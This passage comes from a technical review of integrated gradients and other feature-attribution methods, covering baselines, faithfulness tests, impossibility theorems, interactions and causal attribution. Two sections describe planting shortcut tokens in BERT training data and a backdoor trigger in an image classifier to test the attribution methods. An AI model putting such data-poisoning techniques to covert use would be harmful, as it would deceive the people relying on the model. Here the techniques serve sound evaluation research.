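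Choosing a baseline takes more care here than in an image classifier. An all-zero input to the Singapore networks would describe a traveler aged zero with no income, whose trips are all free and instantaneous. A better baseline is the current situation before a proposed change. Another is a different scenario from the same person, since each person in the survey answered seven questions with different costs and times. Age and income then stay the same along the path, so the method attributes the whole change in probability to the costs, times and other details that differ.

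The more serious difficulty is that the networks themselves are unstable. Wang and colleagues trained the same network 100 times on the same data and compared the elasticities:

| Option | Variable | Average elasticity | Standard deviation across trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Public transit | Public transit cost | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Driving | Driving cost | −1.9 | 5.0 |
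| Driving | Time in the vehicle | −3.2 | 7.4 |

The averages have the expected sign, since people avoid options that cost more or take longer. But the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so an elasticity from a single training could easily have the wrong sign. Accuracy doesn't help to choose among the trainings. Three of them predicted 58.6% to 60.2% of choices correctly but differed widely in how cost affected the probability of driving. In one, the probability fell from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rose from \$7 to \$9. In another, it rose sharply once the cost passed \$25, where there were few data.

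Path attributions should be less sensitive to abrupt local changes like these, because they average the slope over a range. In the first of those networks, an increase in cost from \$7 to \$9 gets an attribution of −0.888 if nothing else changes, however uneven the slope is in between. But averaging along a path can't remove differences between the probabilities that networks predict at its two ends.

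Wang and colleagues recommend averaging over many training runs, which made the curves smoother and more plausible. This is easy with integrated gradients because the attributions are linear. The average of the attributions from 100 networks equals the attribution for their average probability, as long as all the networks use the same baseline and straight-line path. Reporting the spread across networks would also show a planner how much the result depends on chance in training.

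Another remedy is to train the networks to follow the law of demand, which says that people choose an option less as it becomes more expensive. In *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, a later paper with the same main title, Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024) measure how often a network's predictions follow this law and penalize slopes in the wrong direction during training. On travel surveys from Chicago and London, this increased the share of cases that follow the law by about 6 percentage points with large samples and about 20 points with small ones. The networks kept most of their predictive power, and with small samples their predictions improved slightly.

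A path attribution can also reveal a violation of the law. If the cost of driving rises along a straight path and its attribution for the probability of driving is positive, then the slope of that probability with respect to cost must be positive somewhere on the path. The planner should inspect the network's predictions there before concluding that higher costs encourage people to drive. A negative attribution doesn't rule out a violation, because the slope can be positive on part of the path even when its average is negative.

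## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT, an older language model, was trained to judge movie reviews. In one sentence, the word "eastwood" had the highest score under one method, the lowest under two others and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer checking whether the model reacted to actors' names couldn't have told from these scores.

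An attribution is faithful if it matches what the network does when its input changes. A list of the true contributions would make this easy to check, but no such list exists for a trained network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that writing one would require a complete understanding of the network, which attribution is supposed to help provide. Even complete understanding wouldn't settle how to divide the credit, since integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions for a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

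Agreement with human judgment is not a reliable test of whether an attribution is faithful. In *ICE* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty compared the words that people had marked as the reasons for an answer with the words that attention and gradient scores ranked highest in three language models. The overlap had almost no correlation with how well the top-ranked words supported the model's prediction (less than 0.04 in every case). With about 400 examples per model, the comparison could have missed a correlation below about 0.14, but a strong link is unlikely.

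### Removing the top features

The most common test removes the features with the highest attributions and checks how far the prediction falls. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the chosen option, $R$ the set of top-ranked features, $x_{\setminus R}$ the input without them and $x_R$ the input with only them. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

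A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the features in $R$, and low sufficiency, because those features are nearly enough on their own to produce the prediction. A deletion curve extends comprehensiveness by plotting the probability as features are removed one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. A smaller area under the curve is better.

In the three-option network, suppose that removing a feature means setting it to 0:

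| Features removed | Probability of A | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | – |
| $x_2$ | 0.468 | 0.237 |
| $x_1$ | 0.576 | 0.129 |
| Both | 0.333 | 0.372 |

With A's probability as the target, integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ first, and all three measures support that ranking. Comprehensiveness is 0.237 for $x_2$, compared with 0.129 for $x_1$. Keeping only $x_2$ leaves A with a probability of 0.576, so its sufficiency is 0.129. Removing $x_2$ and then $x_1$ lowers A's probability from 0.705 to 0.468 to 0.333. The area under this deletion curve is 0.494, compared with 0.548 when $x_1$ is removed first.

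If removing a feature instead means setting it to $-2$, removing $x_1$ lowers A's probability by 0.659 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by only 0.599, so the same ranking fails the test. Integrated gradients still ranks $x_2$ first when the baseline is changed to match, at $(-2, -2)$, with attributions of 0.376 for $x_2$ and 0.327 for $x_1$. The removal test changes one feature and keeps the other at its actual value, but integrated gradients moves both together, so the two can disagree without an error in either.

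With real networks, removing features can also make an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a black square in it or a sentence with half its words missing. The prediction may then fall because the input is strange, even if the removed features didn't matter. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) reviews several attempts to avoid this. One, called ROAR, retrains the network on damaged images so that they are no longer strange, but the results then describe the retrained network rather than the original. The shape of the damage can also give away the answer, because removing exactly the pixels of a dog leaves a hole with the outline of a dog.

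### Comparing with random removals

A removal score is hard to read by itself, because removing almost anything does some damage. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each ranking with random choices. They keep the top fifth of the words, remove or replace the rest, and compute how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_R) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s$ is the score of the predicted option and $s(\emptyset)$ is its score when the text is empty. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that the ranking beats, so a useless ranking should win about half the time.

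In one example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which retains 79% of the difference, and the ranking wins 92% of its comparisons. Replacing the removed words with words from other reviews lowers the score to 0.61, retention to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

The experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. These are some of the win rates for rankings by attention:

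| Model | Task | Deleting the other words | Replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Does one sentence follow from another? | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Long movie reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 | Short movie reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |

In the first row, the same ranking does far better than chance under one kind of removal and worse than chance under the other. Gaps this large were unusual. In 5 of 28 cases, switching methods moved the win rate across 55%, Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for counting a ranking as faithful. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts but lower ones for most models on long reviews, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very unnatural text.

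Other details of the test also affect the win rate. Rewording GPT-2's prompt lowered its win rate on short reviews from 72.7% to 43.4%. On German texts, keeping half the words instead of a tenth raised the win rate from 47.2% to 66.6%.

The random comparison also revealed rankings that did worse than random ones, which a raw score would not have shown. With deletion, 18 of 56 English results had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those came from gradient rankings. Some of the 18 were too close to 50% to mean much, but GPT-2's gradient ranking won only 29.5% of its comparisons on one task. For the phrase about the gorgeous movie, the gradient in Llama 3.1 8B picked out the word "a". In a related experiment that removed steps of reasoning instead of words, one result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19%, because removing random steps usually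 did even more damage.

Integrated gradients took too much memory for the larger models, so Basu and Chakraborty tested it only on BERT. They call its results strong, but on all five datasets it was significantly better than random on 0% of examples. This is partly because the test used only 100 random sets for BERT, so the best possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing hundreds of examples, a p-value of 1/101 counts as significant only if about a tenth of the examples reach it. Significance is even harder to reach on short texts, because if the test keeps one word out of five, about 20 of the 100 random sets will contain the same word and tie with the ranking. The 0% shows that the rankings rarely beat every random set, but they could still be better than chance.

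### Planting a shortcut in a text classifier

Another approach is to give the network a cause that the researchers know about, and then see whether the attributions find it. Bastings and colleagues did this with shortcuts, simple rules that a classifier can use instead of reading the text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Invent new tokens that never occur in the data, and a rule that links them to the label.
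2. Insert them into copies of existing texts, label the copies by the rule, and add them to the training data, which grows by a fifth.
3. Train one network on the enlarged data and another on the original data, and test both on texts that all contain the shortcut.
4. Rank the tokens by attribution and count how many of the inserted ones are at the top.

They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the last two rules, some training texts contained one of the tokens without the other, so a single token was not a reliable clue.

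The third step establishes which tokens an attribution should highlight, which is otherwise unknown. Networks trained with the shortcut labeled at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly, while those trained without it got 50%, the same as guessing. The inserted tokens must therefore have determined the answers of the networks trained with the shortcut.

The researchers tried eight main versions of integrated gradients, varying the target (probability or logit), the baseline (zero or mask), and the number of steps (100 or 1,000). The LSTM, an older type of language network, has no mask token, so they used its "unknown word" token instead. Precision is the share of shortcut tokens found at the top of the ranking, which means the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table shows precision averaged over three datasets and three rules, with 1,000 steps for integrated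 gradients.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, logit, zero | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, zero | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, mask | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |

On BERT, the best version of integrated gradients found about two thirds of the tokens, while the length of a single gradient found nearly all of them. On the LSTM, integrated gradients was clearly better. A method's good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, and the same is true across rules. On BERT with short reviews, using the padding token as the baseline gave a precision of 0.79 for the single-token rule but only 0.14 for the ordered-pair rule.

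The poor results on BERT may come from how integrated gradients turns a vector into one score, rather than from the path. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered the plain gradient method's precision on BERT from 0.98 to 0.42. Every version of integrated gradients added up the components. Taking their length might have found more of the tokens, but the scores would have lost their sign and no longer satisfied completeness.

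On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine settings, with either target and either number of steps. Bastings and colleagues conclude that the extra steps made no difference. Such exact agreement would be surprising in a network as nonlinear as BERT, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the completeness gap before blaming the baseline.

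More steps helped only when the target was the probability, the baseline was a mask, and the rule was the one that needs a second token. With that combination, precision on short reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.48, probably because a confident model's probability changes mostly within a short stretch of the path, which 100 points may cover poorly.

Using the logit instead of the probability raised precision on BERT with a mask baseline from 0.46 to 0.65. The earlier argument against raw logits doesn't apply here, because these two-option classifiers have only one logit.

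### Planting a backdoor in an image classifier

Yang and colleagues gave an image classifier's errors a known cause by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and changing the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns images with the trigger to the chosen class. The researchers then compute attributions for that wrong answer and restore the pixels with the highest attributions from the clean version of the same image. If the attributions are right, the restored pixels contain the trigger and the network returns to the correct class.

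This repair reduces the problem of strange inputs because each restored image mixes two versions that the network handles well and contains no black squares. Yang and colleagues admit that a half-removed trigger is still new to the network. They also check that the correct class's score recovers when the chosen class's score falls, because a method could lower the latter merely by confusing the network.

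Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained on three image datasets. Single-gradient methods tended to score best, while integrated gradients and its relatives gave more consistent results across the datasets. Methods that integrate along a path generally did better with logits than with probabilities, and the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. They suggest that having more classes spreads the probability more evenly, but this seems inconsistent with a trigger that makes the network choose one class almost every time.

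When Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's bird experiment, probabilities did better than raw logits. The result probably differs from the trigger test because a trigger raises one class in particular, so that class's logit responds strongly to it, whereas with similar birds, attributions for a raw logit also highlight the features they share. For path methods, Yang and colleagues also found that Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which follows the log-odds of a class against the rest, did about as well as the logit. The log-odds therefore fit both sets of results.

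A planted cause is usually strong and confined to a few tokens or pixels, whereas an ordinary prediction may rest on many weak clues. Finding a planted cause is therefore only modest evidence that a method works on ordinary predictions, though failing to find one is strong evidence against it. The test designs remain useful, but BERT and ResNet-18 are old networks, and the rankings of methods on them shouldn't guide a choice for a current language model.

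### Re-encoding the same input

A third kind of test changes something that should make no difference. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with black pixels encoded as 0 and white ones as 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became $-1$ and white became 0. To compensate, they adjusted the constants in the network's first layer. If a neuron there computes $w \cdot x + b$ and $m$ is the shift added to the input, the new constant is $b - w \cdot m$, and

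$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks give the same output for every picture and have the same gradients. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different attributions, because zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. The second set of attributions was therefore computed relative to a white page.

The reply is that the baseline has to shift along with the input. If both shift by $m$, the difference $x - x'$ and the slope at each corresponding point on the path stay the same, so the attribution does too. Kindermans and colleagues found this when they used a black image as the baseline and updated it to the new value of black after the shift.

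The three-option network shows that a fixed baseline of zeros can give badly wrong attributions. Subtracting 1 from both features changes the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. A baseline of zeros is then identical to the input, so both attributions are zero. The old baseline becomes $(-1, -1)$, and a path from there still gives attributions of 0.135 and 0.237.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and the black baseline failed too, with the checkerboard showing up in the attributions. But their "black" was an image filled with the lowest pixel value. A black image encoded in the same way as the digits would have been the checkerboard itself, and using that as the baseline would have left the attributions unchanged. They also made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. They accept that undoing such a shift before the attribution would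 repair many of the methods, but object that every transformation would need its own fix.

Analysts can prevent this error for any constant shift by choosing a picture or text as the baseline and encoding it with the same software as the input. Image software often subtracts an average color, which makes an array of zeros a gray picture rather than a black one. Zero vectors can also cause problems as baselines for text. In BERT, adding a constant vector to every token's embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves all outputs unchanged but changes what a zero vector represents. The mask token's embedding shifts with the others, so attributions measured from a mask-token baseline stay the same.

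Tests that reword the input are harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues changed active sentences to passive and checked whether matching words kept their attribution rank. Their own method, HETA, was more stable than the methods they compared it with. But the model may treat the two sentences differently, in which case a faithful attribution should change. For the re-encoded digits, the algebra rules out such a difference.

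### Comparisons on recent language models

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested integrated gradients on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used 20 steps, with the end-of-text token as the baseline. In one test, they replaced a prompt's sentences with that token, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the deletion curve.

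In the other test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and checked the attributions of the original sentences. An original sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times what an equal split among the original sentences would give it. The table compares integrated gradients with two methods that replace one sentence at a time. Sentence replacement measures how much the log-probability of the output falls, and context length probing measures how much the whole distribution over the vocabulary changes.

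| Model | Measure | Integrated gradients | Context length probing | Sentence replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.257 | 0.233 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | Deletion area | 0.429 | 0.238 | 0.285 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Deletion area | 0.310 | 0.224 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Deletion area | 0.204 | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3 3B | Coverage (higher is better) | 0.551 | 0.411 | 0.237 |
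| Llama 3 8B | Coverage | 0.160 | 0.441 | 0.262 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Coverage | 0.382 | 0.368 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Coverage | 0.582 | 0.423 | 0.230 |

Integrated gradients did poorly on the deletion test for three of the four models but had the best coverage for three of the four. The deletion test favors the two competing methods because they score a sentence by replacing it with the end-of-text token, which is also how the test removes sentences. The coverage test favors methods that spread attribution evenly across sentences. If the irrelevant sentences alternate with the original ones, as in the published example, a method that gave every sentence the same share would get a perfect score without distinguishing the original sentences from the irrelevant ones.

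Walker and Ewetz's main proposal, CAGE, is a method for long answers, in which the prompt influences early sentences and those influence later ones. It computes attributions for each generated sentence, then passes the credit back through earlier sentences to the prompt. When built on integrated gradients, it lowered the deletion area on all four models, for example from 0.257 to 0.229 on the smallest. It also sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so the result no longer shows what counted against the answer.

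Pramanik and colleagues reported a different order among the methods. They used softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which disturb the input according to the attribution scores. On GPT-J and Phi-3, integrated gradients beat ReAgent, a method that replaces words with plausible alternatives, on comprehensiveness for all three datasets. On one dataset with GPT-J, integrated gradients scored 1.87 and ReAgent scored 1.68. The paper's text nevertheless describes ReAgent as consistently second to HETA. In Walker and Ewetz's deletion tests, ReAgent was usually ahead of integrated gradients.

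On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score for integrated gradients dropped to 0.13 on all three datasets, while ReAgent scored 1.15 to 1.55. It is odd for three unrelated datasets to give the same score to two decimals, so someone should repeat the run before concluding that integrated gradients fails on large models.

In both papers, the new method did better in nearly every comparison. HETA had the highest score in every comparison on these measures, and CAGE improved all 40 of the deletion results on mathematics problems. However, the people who propose a method usually run the comparison, and choose the test and the settings for the competing methods. Walker and Ewetz, for example, gave integrated gradients only 20 steps, the bottom of the usual range. These results are good reason not to assume that integrated gradients works well on a new language model, but they don't establish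 which method to use instead. A test on the analyst's own model, with random rankings and gradient times input for comparison, would be more informative.

### What to report

A reader can judge an attribution only by knowing what choices the analyst made in computing and testing it. The checklist below is filled in for A's probability in the three-option network. The intervention in the last row should be a change that could occur in practice, such as a different word or price, and the analyst should choose it before seeing its effect.

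| Item | What to state | Three-option network |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The number attributed, and any foil | Probability of A |
| Baseline | The reference input, how it was encoded, and the network's probabilities there | $(0, 0)$, encoded like the input; 0.333 for each option |
| Path | Its shape, and which features stay fixed | Straight line; none fixed |
| Steps | The number of points and the rule | 4, midpoint rule |
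| Completeness gap | The sum of the attributions against the actual change | 0.373 against 0.372, a gap of 0.2% |
| Sensitivity to the target | The result with another reasonable target | For the log-odds of A over B, $x_1$ falls from 0.135 to 0 |
| Sensitivity to the baseline | The result with another baseline for a similar question | Averaged over the four data inputs, 0.066 and 0.118; same order |
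| Sensitivity to the path | The result on another path | With $x_2$ first, 0.129 and 0.243; same order |
| Sensitivity to the steps | The result with many more steps | No change above 0.001 |
| Intervention | One change to the input, and the new output | Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers A from 0.705 to 0.468 |

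## What an attribution cannot show

In the three-option network, $x_1$ has an attribution of 0.135 for A's probability. This is $x_1$'s share of the rise in that probability along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Even an accurately computed attribution does not show that raising $x_1$ further would make A more likely, that A would have lost without $x_1$, that $x_1$ caused the outcome in the real world, or that $x_1$ was the network's reason for choosing A. People often draw these conclusions from attributions, and any of them may be true in a particular case.

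### Raising a feature further

Suppose a network has a single feature, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The probability of some option is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the input, so completeness sets the attribution at +0.5. Both of these functions fit the description:

$$p(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, \qquad q(x) = 0.2 + 1.5x - x^2$$

The probability $p$ is rising at the input, with a slope of 0.5. The probability $q$ peaks at 0.7625 when $x$ is 0.75 and is falling at the input, with a slope of −0.5. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.2 increases $p$ to 0.8 but reduces $q$ to 0.56. A loan applicant who learned only that her savings had an attribution of +0.5 couldn't tell whether saving more would improve her chances.

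In the three-option network, raising either feature always makes A more likely, because both slopes of A's probability are positive everywhere. But we know this from the formulas for the slopes, not from the attributions.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their main theorem applies to any complete and linear attribution method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, as long as the class of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, for a model that rises near the input, the class must contain another that falls there but gets the same attributions because the two also differ elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

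An analyst who sees only the attribution has to treat $p$ and $q$ alike. If she answers "rising" with probability $r$, she is right with probability $r$ for $p$ and $1 - r$ for $q$. These add up to 1 whatever $r$ is. Bilodeau and colleagues define "no better than random guessing" in this way. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct "yes" among all models for which the answer is yes, and specificity is the lowest chance of a correct "no" among all the others. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

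$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

and tossing a coin without looking at the model already achieves 1.

The result covers three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near an input, as in the example; finding spurious features, which affect the output but shouldn't; and algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. If a probability climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 along the path and falls back to 0.2 at the input, a spurious feature's attribution is zero even though a small change in the feature could still change the output.

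Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, plotting how often a rule based on the attributions gave correct alarms against how often it gave false ones. For integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, the curves often lay close to the diagonal that random guessing would produce. The experiments show that the problem occurs in ordinary networks, but its size is harder to judge because they published the curves without summary scores.

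They propose stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Two evaluations, one at $x = 1$ and one at $x = 1.2$, are enough to find out whether raising $x$ to 1.2 would help. Questions about a whole range of changes take many more evaluations, which is practical for a small loan model but may not be for a large language model with a long prompt. For very small changes, a single gradient at the input can be enough.

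### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that attribution methods satisfying completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does, can fail to answer questions about local behavior. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarizes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

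The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that compare the input with the baseline. For both $p$ and $q$, the attribution correctly gives the difference between the probability at the input and the probability at the baseline. The planner who asked what the existing rail discount had achieved wanted such a comparison, while the planner considering a larger discount was asking about local behavior.

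The theorem also doesn't cover every simple model. For example, in a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its change from the baseline gives the feature's slope everywhere. But restricting the class to a few models isn't always enough, because $p$ and $q$ would have the same attribution even if they were the only two models in the class.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how simple a model has to be. They begin with all the functions that the model might be, given what a person already knows about it. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be those that give the observed prediction, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if

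$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels at $n$ points. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction fails this test, although it is perfectly accurate.

For linear functions, a gradient is informative because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. If the functions can have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle, so it is no longer informative. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is also uninformative if all we know is that the function is differentiable.

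They prove similar results for SHAP but not for integrated gradients, though their argument seems to extend to integrated gradients too. A sufficiently flexible function can change inside a thin tube around the path so that its attributions match any given list, while its values outside the tube stay the same.

Knowing more about the model can make an explanation informative again. Suppose the developer of the one-feature network guarantees that the slope never changes by more than $c$ per unit of $x$. The average slope on the path is 0.5, so the slope at the input must be at least $0.5 - c/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the probability must still be rising at the input. For $q$, $c$ is 2, so the lower bound is −0.5, which equals the slope of $q$ at the input.

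*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that if a model is smooth enough, every attribution method that is complete and linear and gives zero to unused features stays close to gradient times input. Integrated gradients then tells us something about the model's local behavior, but a single gradient provides that information with less computation.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee such limits, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a neighborhood of the input. They doubt that explanations of single decisions could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns people's right to an explanation, without such a guarantee or certificate. Their doubt seems justified when a person wants to know what to change, but less so when the question is how two specific cases differ, because completeness guarantees that the attributions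 sum to the difference between the two outputs for any differentiable network.

### Removing a feature

A large attribution also does not show that the choice depended on the feature, though people take it to mean that. Three targets that combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently illustrate why. Each is 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Target | Attribution of each feature | Target after removing one feature |
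|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ (both needed) | 0.5 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ (each adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ (either is enough) | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the network picks A whenever the target is above 0.25. Removing one feature then changes the choice in the first row but not in the other two. Yet the attributions are the same in every row, and they would be under any other method that satisfies completeness and symmetry, because these two properties together force an equal split.

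Integrated gradients gives one number per feature, which is too few to show how the features interact. Two features that can each be present or absent produce four combinations, and 20 features produce more than a million. When the effect of one feature depends on another, the method divides their joint effect between the two attributions without marking it as shared.

For two features, we can measure the interaction with four runs of the network:

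$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

This gives 1 when both features are needed, 0 when each adds half, and −1 when either is enough. It is −0.006 for A's probability in the three-option network, so attributions leave out very little there.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed a way to measure interactions without running every combination. An attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time to see how feature $j$ affected the attribution of feature $i$. Their method, Integrated Hessians, gives each pair of different features the score

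$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes with the other. A feature's main effect, $\Gamma_{ii}$, is its attribution minus its pair scores. The main effects and pair scores add up to the change in the target.

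For the three targets in the table, $\Gamma_{12}$ is 0.25, 0 and −0.25, so its sign distinguishes them. The sizes are harder to interpret. For $x_1x_2$, each feature has a main effect of 0.25, although neither changes the output on its own.

Attributions can also completely fail to reveal an interaction. In an example from Janizek and colleagues, a network gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on. The baseline has both features off, and the input with both on has the same output and attributions as the baseline. Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction between the two features. A simple formula for this behavior is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, both attributions are zero, but removing either feature raises the output to 1.

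Janizek and colleagues compared how two models handled negation in the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT called it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network, trained from scratch, called it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". The interactions suggest that only DistilBERT had learned how "not" changes the meaning of "bad".

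The method uses second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the researchers first replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation. It scores pairs of tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens has nearly half a million pairs. Interactions among three or more tokens don't get their own scores. In a simulated test with ten features and 20 known interactions, the method identified the important interactions faster than the other methods tested, except for an approximate Shapley method that takes far more computation. The researchers estimated that the Shapley method would take about 1,000 hours for 500 features.

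To find out whether a choice depended on a particular feature, an analyst can simply remove the feature and run the network again. If the question is what would have had to be different, the right tool is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a changed input that leads to another choice. In its strong form, as Günther and colleagues define it, this is the smallest such change:

$$\min_v \|v\| \quad \text{such that the choice at } x + v \text{ differs from the choice at } x$$

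At $(1, 1)$ in the three-option network, the smallest change that alters the choice is lowering $x_2$ to just below 0, a distance of just over 1. The network then picks B. If only $x_1$ changes, it must fall below −0.5 to alter the choice, and the network then picks C. The attributions of 0.135 and 0.237 do not show how far the inputs must move or which option the network would then pick.

Software usually searches for a nearby input that leads the network to a different choice, but it can't prove that the input it finds is the nearest. That input shows one change that would have altered the choice, though a smaller change might have done so too.

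### Inputs that depend on one another

Integrated gradients treats each input as something that can change on its own, but in the world, changing one input often changes others. In the transport example, $x_1$ is a discount on rail and bus, and $x_2$ is a faster rail service. Setting only $x_1$ to 0 in the network lowers rail's probability from 0.705 to 0.576. But if the discount attracted extra passengers, and their demand led to half of the improvement in the service, then without the discount the service would have improved only half as much. The input would then be $(0, 0.5)$, which gives 0.452. In that case, the discount's effect in the world is a rise of 0.254, rather than the 0.129 found by changing $x_1$ alone.

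Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, extend the method to inputs like these. (It shares the abbreviation CIG with Hentschel's Canonical Integrated Gradients but is unrelated to it.) The analyst supplies a causal graph, which has an arrow from each feature to the features it influences and contains no loops. The attribution of feature $i$ then has two parts:

$$R_i = \int_0^1 u_i\,s_i\,d\alpha \;+\; (x_i - x'_i)\sum_{j}\int_0^1 m_{ij}\,s_j\,d\alpha$$

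Here $s_i$ is the slope of the target for feature $i$ at position $\alpha$, $u_i$ is the part of the feature's speed that its own causes don't explain, and $m_{ij}$ is how far feature $j$ moves for each unit that $i$ moves. The sum runs over the features $j$ that $i$ directly influences. The first part is the direct effect. The second part moves credit from each feature $j$ to $i$, in proportion to how much $i$ moved $j$. The method still uses only points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, and it redistributes the ordinary attributions without changing their total.

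In the example, $x_2 = 0.5x_1$ plus a remainder that the discount doesn't explain. The method therefore moves half of the attribution for faster service ($x_2$) to the discount ($x_1$), which gives 0.254 for the discount and 0.118 for faster service. The discount's figure matches its effect in the world to three decimals because the features hardly interact in this network.

The log-odds of rail over bus equal $x_2$, so integrated gradients gives the discount, $x_1$, zero attribution for this contrast. The causal method gives it 0.5 because the discount affected the comparison by improving the service. Counting this indirect effect necessarily violates the dummy axiom, since the log-odds do not depend directly on $x_1$.

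The method needs an accurate enough causal graph and a second model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. It assumes that whatever the causes don't explain is added to the prediction. If something outside the data influences two features, the method wrongly counts that influence as part of their direct effects.

Michiels and colleagues compared a causal attribution method with integrated gradients. On artificial data with known causal effects, the causal method ranked the features that have no causes of their own almost perfectly, while integrated gradients did much worse. They gave the causal method the true equations linking the features, so this result shows what it can do when the analyst knows the causes. On simulated gene activity, the causal method was the best at finding the genes that drive the process, again using the true causal graph.

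In the third experiment, the network predicted whether real cells had been exposed to interferon, a protein involved in immune responses. Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the researchers built one from a database of known gene relationships. The causal method ranked regulatory genes that respond to interferon well above the rest, and its enrichment score was two to three times as large as those of the other methods. Integrated gradients did better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells. The better method therefore depends on whether a biologist is looking for regulators or for the strongest signs of exposure.

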